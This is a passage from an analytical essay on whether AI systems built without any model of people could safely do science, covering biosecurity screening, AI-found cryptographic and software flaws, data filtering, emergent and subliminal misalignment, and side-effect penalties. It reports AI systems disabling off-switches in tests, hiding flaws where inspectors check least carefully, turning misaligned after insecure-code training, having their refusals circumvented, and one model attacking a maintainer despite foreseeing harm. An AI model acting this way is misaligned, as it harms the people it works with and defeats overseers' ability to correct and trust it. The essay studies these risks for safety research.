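Urbina, Ekins and colleagues described the experiment in a 2022 paper. They made the reversal deliberately, unlike the accidental sign change in OpenAI's code, and Urbina said the run was no different from the company's usual searches for drugs. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher who was not involved, objected that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. The experiment is good evidence that people can easily redirect such software, but not that the software brings anyone much closer to having a weapon.

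A protein's effects depend largely on its shape, and AI can now find very different amino acid sequences that should fold into nearly the same shape. This helps researchers who want a more stable medicine, but it creates a problem for companies that make DNA to order, which screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether freely available design software could produce variants of harmful proteins that this screening would miss. They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. After an update, it missed about 3%.

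The study was done entirely on computers, so it is unclear how many of the variants would still be harmful. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA, said "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

Design programs that work mainly with biological sequences and structures are among the closest things in wide use to a human-blind AI. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that such models do not represent a user's intent and so cannot refuse a request. Experience with them is therefore some of the best evidence on what happens when nearly all the safeguards must come from outside the AI.

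### Correct results that weaken encryption

A mathematical result can be dangerous because it is correct. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Such schemes let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For a deliberately weak version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

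Nobody had deployed HAWK, so finding the weakness early was a clear benefit. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the US government's standards process on 29 July. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, notes that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. Others with a similar AI could probably have found it too.

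By December, AI had found weaknesses in encryption that people already rely on. Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) reports that the two companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had referred to the findings when it told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, the companies have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, but say that the US government's post-quantum standards are not.

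A few days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published four papers based on results from an internal version of Claude (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). One gives new methods for attacking two of those standards with a quantum computer, but the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of the same family of encryption. Such research can therefore show people which encryption to trust as well as which to replace.

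A blind system could in principle find any of these results, because the mathematics does not depend on who uses the encryption. It would be much worse at recognising what a result means for people. Someone could give it a cipher as an unlabelled set of equations, much as a university can turn its exam timetable into a puzzle about numbered items. The system would solve the equations without warning anybody that bank transfers depended on their being hard to solve.

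### Software flaws and the time it takes to fix them

A maintainer can use a description of a software flaw to repair it, but an attacker can use the same description to break in. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software Anthropic tested it on, including several major encryption libraries.

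Finding a flaw requires knowledge of software, which a blind system could have. Fixing it takes longer, because people have to confirm the report, test a fix and persuade users to install it. According to Anthropic, by July 2026 language models were finding so many bugs that people struggled to keep up with sorting, confirming and fixing them.

Suppose an AI reports 500 software flaws a week and maintainers fix 50. After ten weeks, 4,500 known flaws remain, and anyone who steals the list can exploit them. A faster search would lengthen the list without making anybody safer. Having the AI write the repairs too would help, but somebody would still have to check that they don't break behaviour customers rely on. The AI's owner could instead limit the search to what maintainers can handle, though attackers with a similar AI would not follow that limit.

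### Refusal as a safeguard

Defenders of blind systems can argue that dual-use outputs are no special problem, because people decide which tasks to give the system and who receives the answers, just as they decide who uses a laboratory centrifuge and for what. Blindness even has an advantage, because users can't talk a blind system out of a fixed limit on predicted toxicity when it can't understand their excuses. With a chatbot, they can sometimes get past a refusal by inventing a harmless reason for their request.

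Critics can reply that blindness removes a safeguard. An AI that models people may notice that a question about poisons follows an hour of complaints about a neighbour, and refuse to answer. A blind system can refuse only by subject, so it has to treat that user the same as a scientist developing an antidote. It must either answer both and help a would-be poisoner, or refuse both and possibly delay the antidote.

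How much is lost by making an AI blind to human impact here depends on how well refusal works, and the evidence is not encouraging. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now surpass PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently circumvent the models' safeguards. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein designs were. Users can retrain a model to stop refusing if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An AI may also foresee harm and proceed anyway, as Mythos 5 did when it predicted that its attack would hurt a real maintainer.

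Even an AI that infers intent well would turn away many honest users for each malicious one, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose ten out of a million requests for protein designs are malicious, and the AI refuses 90% of those and 1% of the others. It stops nine malicious requests and about 10,000 honest ones. A developer might accept that to prevent a pandemic, but probably not to prevent a mild illness.

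An AI's refusal still has value when nobody else will check the request. If outside checks stop eight of ten malicious requests and refusal would have stopped one of the other two, an AI blind to human impact lets one extra request through. The last request gets through whether or not the AI understands people, so a task can be dangerous even when blindness adds little risk.

### How well outside safeguards work

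If the AI can't refuse, people have to stop the misuse before or after it produces the output. What they can do afterwards depends on what else an attacker needs:

| Output | What an attacker still needs | Who could still prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecule | Ingredients, equipment and skill | Chemical suppliers |
| Redesigned protein | DNA, a laboratory and skill | DNA companies |
| Attack on encryption | A computer and something worth decrypting | Whoever replaces the encryption in time |
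| Software flaw | A computer and a target without the repair | Maintainers, and users who install updates |

The need for physical skill has been a substantial barrier in biology. In a randomised study of 153 participants described by Chan and colleagues, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although novices with access made slightly more progress on some steps. In a separate study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some researchers argue that the skill barrier is already lower than such laboratory studies suggest. Automated laboratories could lower it further, because a robot can follow written instructions that a novice would get wrong.

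Synthesis screening, in which companies check DNA orders, is the best-tested outside safeguard. It can work even if the designer used an AI that nobody controls, since the designer still needs the DNA. If the sequence itself is dangerous, the company can flag it without knowing the customer's intent, though it may have to verify that the customer has a good reason to want it. Wittmann and colleagues' study shows that screening can catch up with new design software. But the 3% of variants that screening still missed came from a test with software available at the time, and better design programs may produce variants that are harder to detect.

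*BioFirewall* (2026) notes that some researchers want sequences screened for what they do, not just what they resemble. Because each company sees only the orders it receives, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share information about suspicious orders, and that manufacturers build screening into machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

**Access control** works earlier, by limiting who can use the AI. Urbina and Ekins's team proposed checking people's credentials before letting them use potentially dangerous software. This is a good substitute for an AI's judgement of intent, because an official can telephone a university or inspect a laboratory, while a chatbot usually has only what the user types. It protects less well against insiders who already have permission.

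Access control also fails once developers publish a model's weights, because anyone can then run an unmonitored copy. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of AI tools for biology that examined 57 advanced ones in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no correlation between a tool's usefulness for misuse and how hard it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have restricted the riskier tools more. Developers can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model before publishing it, but retraining can restore some of it.

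Open models weaken the protection that comes from combining safeguards. Suppose access control stops 80% of malicious users, and synthesis screening independently stops 95% of those who reach it. Then 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% get through both. But malicious users who download an open model face only the screening, so 5% of them get through.

**Staged release** gives defenders time to prepare before everyone else learns of a danger. Eric Horvitz, who led the protein project, says in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that the team spent ten months quietly developing and distributing the screening update before publishing its findings. Anthropic likewise told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before it told the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not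 publish their methods for the weaknesses announced in December and will switch their own systems by mid-2027.

The delay helps only until somebody else makes the same discovery, and two companies had already found weaknesses separately. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with public weights are three to 12 months behind the best ones. If a model with public weights could find the weaknesses six months from now, anyone could look for them by June 2027. The two companies expect to finish changing their own systems at about that time, and many other organisations will probably take longer. New encryption also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored. Martin notes that some of those could still do damage if decrypted a decade later.

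**Output screening**, in which people or programs inspect each result before releasing it, suits a blind system best when the danger is measurable, such as a molecule's predicted toxicity. It can be slow for new mathematics. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, though the full cipher remains secure. Finding the attack took about a week, but according to Anthropic, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. An attack that works in practice may therefore be quick for both reviewers and thieves to confirm.

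Reviewers also have to know who depends on the encryption or software a result affects, and they can't learn this from a system that is blind to human impact. They may be able to keep up with a few important results a month but would struggle with thousands of software flaws, and a company that sells answers has a reason not to wait for their review.

### The vulnerable-world objection

All these safeguards are meant to stop people who want to do harm. Hubinger raised a different worry, that STEM AI's inventions might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned with what people want. Hubinger called this a "vulnerable world situation", after Bostrom's idea that some technologies would by default devastate any civilisation that developed them.

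Suppose a blind system designs a chip that cuts the cost of an AI training run from $10 billion to $1 billion. The chip works as promised, leaks no secrets and goes only to honest buyers who intend no harm. Many more companies can now afford a training run, and each may build a powerful AI that models people in detail. Screening the buyers for malice would not prevent this.

Hubinger considered this a particular weakness of STEM AI because the paper's other ten proposals could all contribute to alignment research. STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it doesn't model humans, so it can't work on aligning other AIs with them. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because a blind system could help contain a dangerous AI by proving that a program has no exploitable bugs or by designing hardware that is harder to break into. But it could not judge whether people would accept an AI's goals.

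Hubinger suggested concentrating STEM AI on technologies that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer), but thought it quite unclear whether this would be possible or would help. A working emulation would also be a very detailed human model, so other AIs with access to it could learn the knowledge of humans that the designers had kept out of STEM AI.

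In a more hopeful scenario from Hubinger's paper, the inventions give their owners a decisive lead, which they use to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. The owners would have to keep the lead and use it for safety instead of profit. The cryptographic discoveries suggest that a lead could be short. But if rivals would soon invent the same chip anyway, the blind system adds only a little danger by making the chip arrive sooner. The objection is strongest for inventions that nobody else was close to making.

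Anyone who offers a blind system's services therefore has to consider how people will use the output, as well as whether the system can do the task well. A blind system can be good at finding flaws in code, because a flaw exists regardless of what anybody believes. A hospital takes little risk if it searches its own software and has engineers ready to repair it. If a company sold the same search to anonymous customers for use on any hospital's software, the AI would do the task just as well, but the service would be dangerous.

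## Whether blindness to people can be produced and kept

Giving a task to a human-blind AI makes sense only if developers can build one and it stays blind while it works. They could train it in a world without people, filter people out of its training data, or train an ordinary model and then try to make it forget what it learned about people. The first method has produced excellent narrow systems, but none of the three has yet produced a blind system with broad scientific ability.

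### Worlds without people

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with only the rules and no human games to learn from. It won all 100 games against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGeometry also learned without human examples.

Both systems could practise without limit because a program could set the problems and mark the answers. In the 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and Shah, Donald Hobson suggested that such methods suit problems a computer could solve by trying every possibility if it had unlimited time. Garrabrant hoped that engineers could turn questions such as how to build a quantum computer into mathematical problems of this sort. Shah would have bet against a system trained this way learning to reason well about science in general, because it is much easier to learn reasoning from people than to rediscover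 it. The 2026 proofs fit Shah's view, since Claude had learned from human text, but they don't show that a blind system could never catch up.

### Filtering out a narrow subject

Developers who need human text can try to remove the unwanted parts before training. The most thorough tests of this approach involve dangerous science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They listed technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every training document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training.

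The filtered models scored about as well as chance on questions about this biology when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on a smaller set of data. The filtering withstood up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50, which is cheap for an attacker who has the text.

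The developers of a blind AI would worry more about the system regaining its knowledge of people in ordinary use than about attackers. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models did not regain the missing biology knowledge. However, they could answer questions about it when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A blind AI might similarly use a description of its reviewers left in a project folder.

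Filtering single words or phrases from training data can work better than dropping whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical content as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they dropped whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

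The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, and they learned to refuse medical questions more readily. This is encouraging for Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, which has to recognise when a problem is about to involve minds. But the filtered models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a filtered system may recognise a forbidden subject but be unable to make finer distinctions within it.

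Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, has been much less durable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a test in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. The researchers who ran the test concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge rather than removing it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got better results by suppressing knowledge while the model was still forming. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text would bring each model, with about a billion parameters, back to the level of an unfiltered one:

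| Method | Medical text needed to undo it (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 |

Suppression made the filtering about 20 times harder to undo, but two million tokens is still only about as much text as 15 novels.

A model that is slow to relearn a subject isn't necessarily ignorant of it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rearrange the numbers inside O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model without changing its outputs. Under one kind of fine-tuning, the rearranged model was slower to recover than the filtered model, even though it had lost none of its knowledge. The paper also points out that even perfect filtering does not determine how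 easily a model can learn the missing material later.

### Why people are harder to filter out

Dangerous virology has its own vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents, but almost every document contains information about people. A recipe that warns cooks not to panic if the sauce splits contains a little information about how people behave, as does a software manual that lists the most common mistake first.

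O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. Knowledge of people includes some precise facts, such as the results of psychology experiments, but much of it is spread thinly across ordinary writing, which helps to explain why it is hard to filter out.

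Suppose a filter catches 99% of the unwanted text in a collection of a trillion tokens. It would miss 10 million tokens about dangerous viruses if such text made up 0.1% of the collection, but 5 billion tokens that reveal something about how people think if such text made up half. Scattered text probably teaches a model less than the concentrated medical articles in Glarou and Jaggi's test, but models can still learn from it. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They also found that a poor filter can work well if developers set it to remove more, but a filter strict enough to remove what reveals how people think would leave hardly any human-written text.

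A model can also infer part of a missing subject from related ones. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences, not human text. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered ones made about 36% of that improvement, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the rest for at most about $80 of computing time. An AI trained without text about people might likewise infer a good deal about them from text about apes, markets and door handles. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

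Ordinary language models have learned to reason about minds without anyone designing them to. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. In a typical test, Anna puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and her brother moves it to the fridge. To predict that Anna will look for it in the cupboard, a model has to track her false belief. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that the stronger commercial models were scoring at or sometimes above the human average on standard tests. Critics of the early results had objected that the training data contained the test questions and their answers.

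In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) tested several open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. General reading comprehension had improved across the models, but their accuracy fell as the questions about minds became harder. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. A low score would also be weak evidence of blindness, because a system could fail a test question about minds and still know that busy reviewers skip appendices.

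### Insecure code and number sequences

Two experiments show that training on formal data, such as code or numbers, can affect more than how a model handles that data if the model has already learned from human text. This makes filtering harder to rely on.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

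*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational version had the same flaws, so the code alone probably didn't cause the change. The model seems to have responded to the implication that the assistant was harming users without telling them.

Later results vary greatly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. In another attempt, the misalignment rate stayed well under 1%, and the educational version also raised it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and 13 sets of training data. Susceptibility differed widely between models, with no clear link to size, and all became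 less coherent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect can depend on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

The implied malice may not be necessary. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes fine-tuning models on two sets of unusual but harmless preferences. By its measure, 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers were misaligned, close to the 4.01% that other researchers had reported for insecure code. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from unusual training of any kind.

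One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code brings out a malicious one. If so, a system that had never learned about people would have no such character to bring out. The same training would still teach it to write insecure code, which is dangerous, but not to advocate enslaving people. Nobody appears to have tested this on such a system.

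The second experiment used data with even less apparent meaning. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining sequences. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

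Misalignment spread in the same way. Teachers that had been through the insecure-code training passed it on through worked solutions to maths problems and through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. In one of these tests, students gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved that if both start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Simon Schrodi and colleagues reported later in 2025 that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

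A blind system trained from scratch should therefore not inherit a chatbot's traits from the chatbot's number sequences, at least by this route. But this kind of transfer doesn't depend on human text. In a small test, an image network learned to recognise over half of a set of handwritten digits from its teacher's outputs on random noise, without seeing any digits in training. If developers made two copies of a blind system and taught one about people, the other might pick up some of that knowledge if it were trained on the first one's formal work. Developers can avoid this by never training a blind system on the output of a related system that isn't blind.

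### Learning about people after training

A system that is blind to people when training ends might not stay that way. Shah thought STEM AI would be less risky than training with human feedback if the system were only somewhat more capable than people, but far more frightening if it were vastly more capable. A system with goals will probably seek more resources. To get them, it has to learn about the outside world, which includes people, and it might learn about them very quickly and then act against them.

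Suppose that a system aims to solve as many problems as possible, and that understanding its operators would let it obtain enough extra computers to solve 1,000 more. If learning about them takes as long as solving 5,000 problems, it will solve more by ignoring them. If a far more capable system can learn the same things in the time it takes to solve 50 problems, it gains 950 by doing so. Greater ability therefore makes people worth studying, even though the goal is the same. The system would not have to suspect in advance that people exist, because a search for more computers would lead it to whoever controls them.

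This argument requires a system that chooses answers for their later consequences. Hubinger therefore suggested two ways to keep STEM AI inside its sandbox. Developers could try to prevent it from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal, or they could ensure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it judges each answer by a fixed standard and ignores what happens afterward.

An AI that is blind to people could still build a system that isn't. A factory might ask a blind AI for a program that predicts machine breakdowns. The AI writes a learning program, the factory trains it on years of maintenance records, and the program learns that one night supervisor signs off inspections without doing them. The original AI is still blind, so an overseer who inspects only that AI will find nothing wrong. Hubinger notes that every proposal for safe AI has trouble extending its guarantees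 to the systems an AI creates, but considers the problem especially serious for STEM AI. Developers would have to inspect each new system too, or forbid the AI to write programs that learn.

An AI may not need to know about people in particular to deceive them. A listener to the 2021 conversation suggested that an AI that reasons about agents in general could attack whoever runs its sandbox without knowing they are human. For example, it could work out that any inspector with limited time will check some results less carefully than others, and hide a flaw where checking takes the most time. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents in general frightening, though less so than reasoning about humans, and was unsure whether a very powerful system could do without it. Shah thought a plan to exclude dangerous reasoning should exclude this too.

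That much wider ban would make some technical work harder. An AI could still secure a chip by following the rule that nothing an outsider can observe may depend on the secret, because that rule doesn't involve an attacker's choices. But it could not design an auction that discourages false bids, because that requires reasoning about what bidders gain by lying. AlphaGo Zero's training environment contained no people, yet the program became very good at anticipating an opponent.

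### Safety that depends on a secret

Christiano considered hiding information about people from an AI trained to answer questions. Such an AI might learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true, which it could hardly do if it knew nothing about people. But Christiano thought some information would inevitably leak, since human artefacts reveal how their makers reason. The training could also reveal information about people, because an AI has to learn how people describe the world to answer their questions, even if other facts about them are hidden.

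The broader objection is that safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. Cryptographers avoid relying on this kind of secrecy. They assume that attackers know how a cipher works, and they keep only the key secret because they can replace it if it leaks, which isn't possible with facts about how people think once an AI has learned them.

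Developers could instead train the AI so that a second program cannot extract facts about people from the AI's internal workings. Christiano pointed out that the second program must not already contain those facts, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had extracted them. But if developers keep the program too weak to learn the facts independently, the AI may store them in a form the program can't read. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well. He conceded that hiding information defeats some specific arguments for expecting dishonest answers, and said he might return to the idea if everything else failed.

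Garrabrant answered the worry about far more capable systems by saying that people should use blind systems only for a limited period and up to a limited level of ability. After that they would need other systems, because at some point human values have to shape the future. Garrabrant accepted that this postpones the problem of aligning an AI that understands people. Shah was content to postpone it, and agreed that a method doesn't have to work for the most intelligent system physically possible.

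The reply also weakens the secrecy objection, because a secret is easier to keep for a short time. If the chance of a serious leak is 1% a month, the chance of at least one is about 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. The real monthly risk would probably rise as the system improved, which is another reason to stop early.

A limit on ability is harder to check than a time limit. Developers would have to test how much the system could work out about people without teaching it about them in the process, and a system that improves quickly could exceed the limit between tests.

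## Whether tasks that tolerate blindness are useful enough

If people plan to retire a blind system after a few years, it has to achieve enough in that time to justify building it. It would be a poor choice for policy advice, long-term medical care or interface design, so its value has to come from work in areas such as proofs, materials and cooling systems.

### Garrabrant's three claims

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant claimed that AI that doesn't model people can do powerful scientific and technical work, that it may be substantially safer than AI that does, and that its work might be enough to "save the world", meaning to get humanity safely past the arrival of very powerful AI. Garrabrant gave a moderate probability to such systems being significantly easier to align and a small but non-negligible probability to their being enough, but still thought the three claims together were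 likely enough to deserve a lot of attention.

Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim. Shah already believed, because of Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction program AlphaFold, that AI can do some superhuman science without modelling people, but thought a blind system was unlikely to reason well about science in general. Shah agreed that blindness would lower the risk from a system only somewhat more capable than people, but expected oversight to make non-blind systems safe enough. Shah also thought scientific knowledge alone was unlikely to save the world, but was less than 99% confident of this.

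Small differences of this kind multiply. In a made-up example, someone who gives the three claims probabilities of 50%, 60% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier claims are true, gets a 3% probability that all three are true. Someone who gives them 40%, 50% and 5% gets 1%.

The two disagreed more about the alternatives. Shah favoured methods such as iterated amplification, in which an AI learns from human experts who have AI assistants, and thought this approach more than 100 times as likely to work. Garrabrant considered it one of the best plans available but wasn't satisfied with any plan, so he wanted researchers to study systems that would fail in a different way. There may be more reason to fund an approach that is unlikely to work if the main approach will probably fail too.

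### Ten bits and 1,024 designs

Shah had given a more general argument against blind systems in 2019. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want very few of them. Each bit of information about what people want rules out half of the possibilities, so a useful system needs many bits. But a system with that much information, Shah argued, understands people very well, so it has a human model and all the dangers that come with one. A system without the information would be limited in how useful it could be, like an early version of Apple's assistant Siri compared with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

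Suppose an AI has 1,024 designs for a water pump and only one is what an engineer wants. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the AI can find it with ten yes-or-no facts that each halve the list. With only seven of those facts, eight designs remain, and a random pick would be right one time in eight.

But the engineer can supply all ten bits in the specification. "It must fit through a 60 cm door" might rule out half the designs, and "it must contain no lead" half of the rest. The AI has to measure pumps to apply these rules, but it doesn't need to know who uses the door or why anybody minds lead. The rules contain information about what people want, but they don't help the AI predict what anyone will believe or do. Shah's inference from many bits to a dangerous model of humans therefore fails when people can write the bits down as physical or formal tests.

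Some tasks also need far fewer bits than the number of options suggests. If 256 of the 1,024 pumps are acceptable, the AI needs only log₂(1,024 / 256) = 2 bits. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true will accept any valid proof, so once the statement is fixed, Lean can provide the rest of the information the AI needs by checking its proofs.

Shah's argument is much stronger when people can't list their requirements. Someone planning a parent's funeral could hardly write down every remark that might hurt a relative. An AI with a good model of people could guess many of them, while a blind one would have to be told about them. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect blind systems to be useless for many tasks, but a weak reason to expect this for all tasks.

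### A penalty that needs no human model

Even for physical work, a complete specification is hard to write. A factory owner who asks a robot to make widgets also wants it not to spill paint, break the conveyor belt or injure anybody. A general rule against side effects could cover requirements that nobody listed. If the rule worked without a model of humans, blind systems could safely take on more tasks.

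Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a rule called attainable utility preservation. Besides its main reward R, the AI gets a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the AI could expect to earn for that goal after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

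penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The designers choose λ, which sets how cautious the AI is. The reasoning behind the penalty is that a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases, probably including some that people have but forgot to mention. The penalty also counts gains in ability. If it counted only losses, an AI that expected to be switched off could prevent the shutdown without being penalized.

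In a small made-up case, a robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. The short route to the exit wedges a crate in a corner and leaves the goals worth 4 and 9, a penalty of 7. The long route leaves them worth 9.5 and 10, a penalty of 0.5, but the robot arrives later and earns less. The formula divides both penalties by 20:

| Route | Reward | Penalty / 20 | Adjusted reward if λ = 0.67 | Adjusted reward if λ = 0.2 |
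|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wedges the crate | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Long, leaves the crate alone | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.88 | 0.895 |

The cautious robot takes the long route, and the less cautious one wedges the crate. If reaching the exit ends the robot's activity, all its auxiliary goals become worthless, so the penalty is 20 and the adjusted reward for finishing is 1 − λ. This reward is negative when λ is above 1, so a robot that is too cautious scores higher by never finishing.

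Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds. An AI using the full method left the crate movable, avoided a pacing person and didn't disable its off-switch. It also rescued a vase from a conveyor belt without then putting it back on the belt to break, and it didn't interfere with a pallet that was already moving. An ordinary learning system failed the first three tests. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough for the method to work.

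The successful AI had a perfect model of each world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off-switch because the penalty for doing so was too small, as a simple example shows. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the AI stays on, with each later step worth 0.996 times the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. If the AI does nothing now but can still disable the switch on the next step, the value is 249. Disabling the switch immediately therefore incurs a penalty of only 1, although it makes a difference of about 250 compared with being shut down.

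### Results in a larger world

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which cells live and die by fixed rules. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a program derived from random exploration of the game. The main reward ignored damage to green cells, which counted as the side effect.

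Across four tasks, the AI with the penalty did 27.8%, about 75%, 63% and 39% as much damage as an ordinary one. It earned less reward than the ordinary AI in the third task but 11% more in the fourth. A cruder method, which penalised any change from the starting state, did less damage in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the fourth, where new cells kept appearing by themselves, it usually earned nothing.

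These results are encouraging for physical side effects, but the researchers tested each AI on the levels it had trained on. When they made the penalty too strong, the AI stopped moving. The person in the grid worlds was also just an obstacle that could get hurt, with no beliefs or plans, so the tests didn't measure harm that comes from people's reactions.

Turner and colleagues also warn that an AI may have distant effects that don't change its own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. Ozone loss from CFCs is probably an example. Damage to the ozone layer decades later would hardly affect what a chemistry program can do, so the penalty would give the program little reason to choose another refrigerant.

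### Why the penalty can't replace a specification

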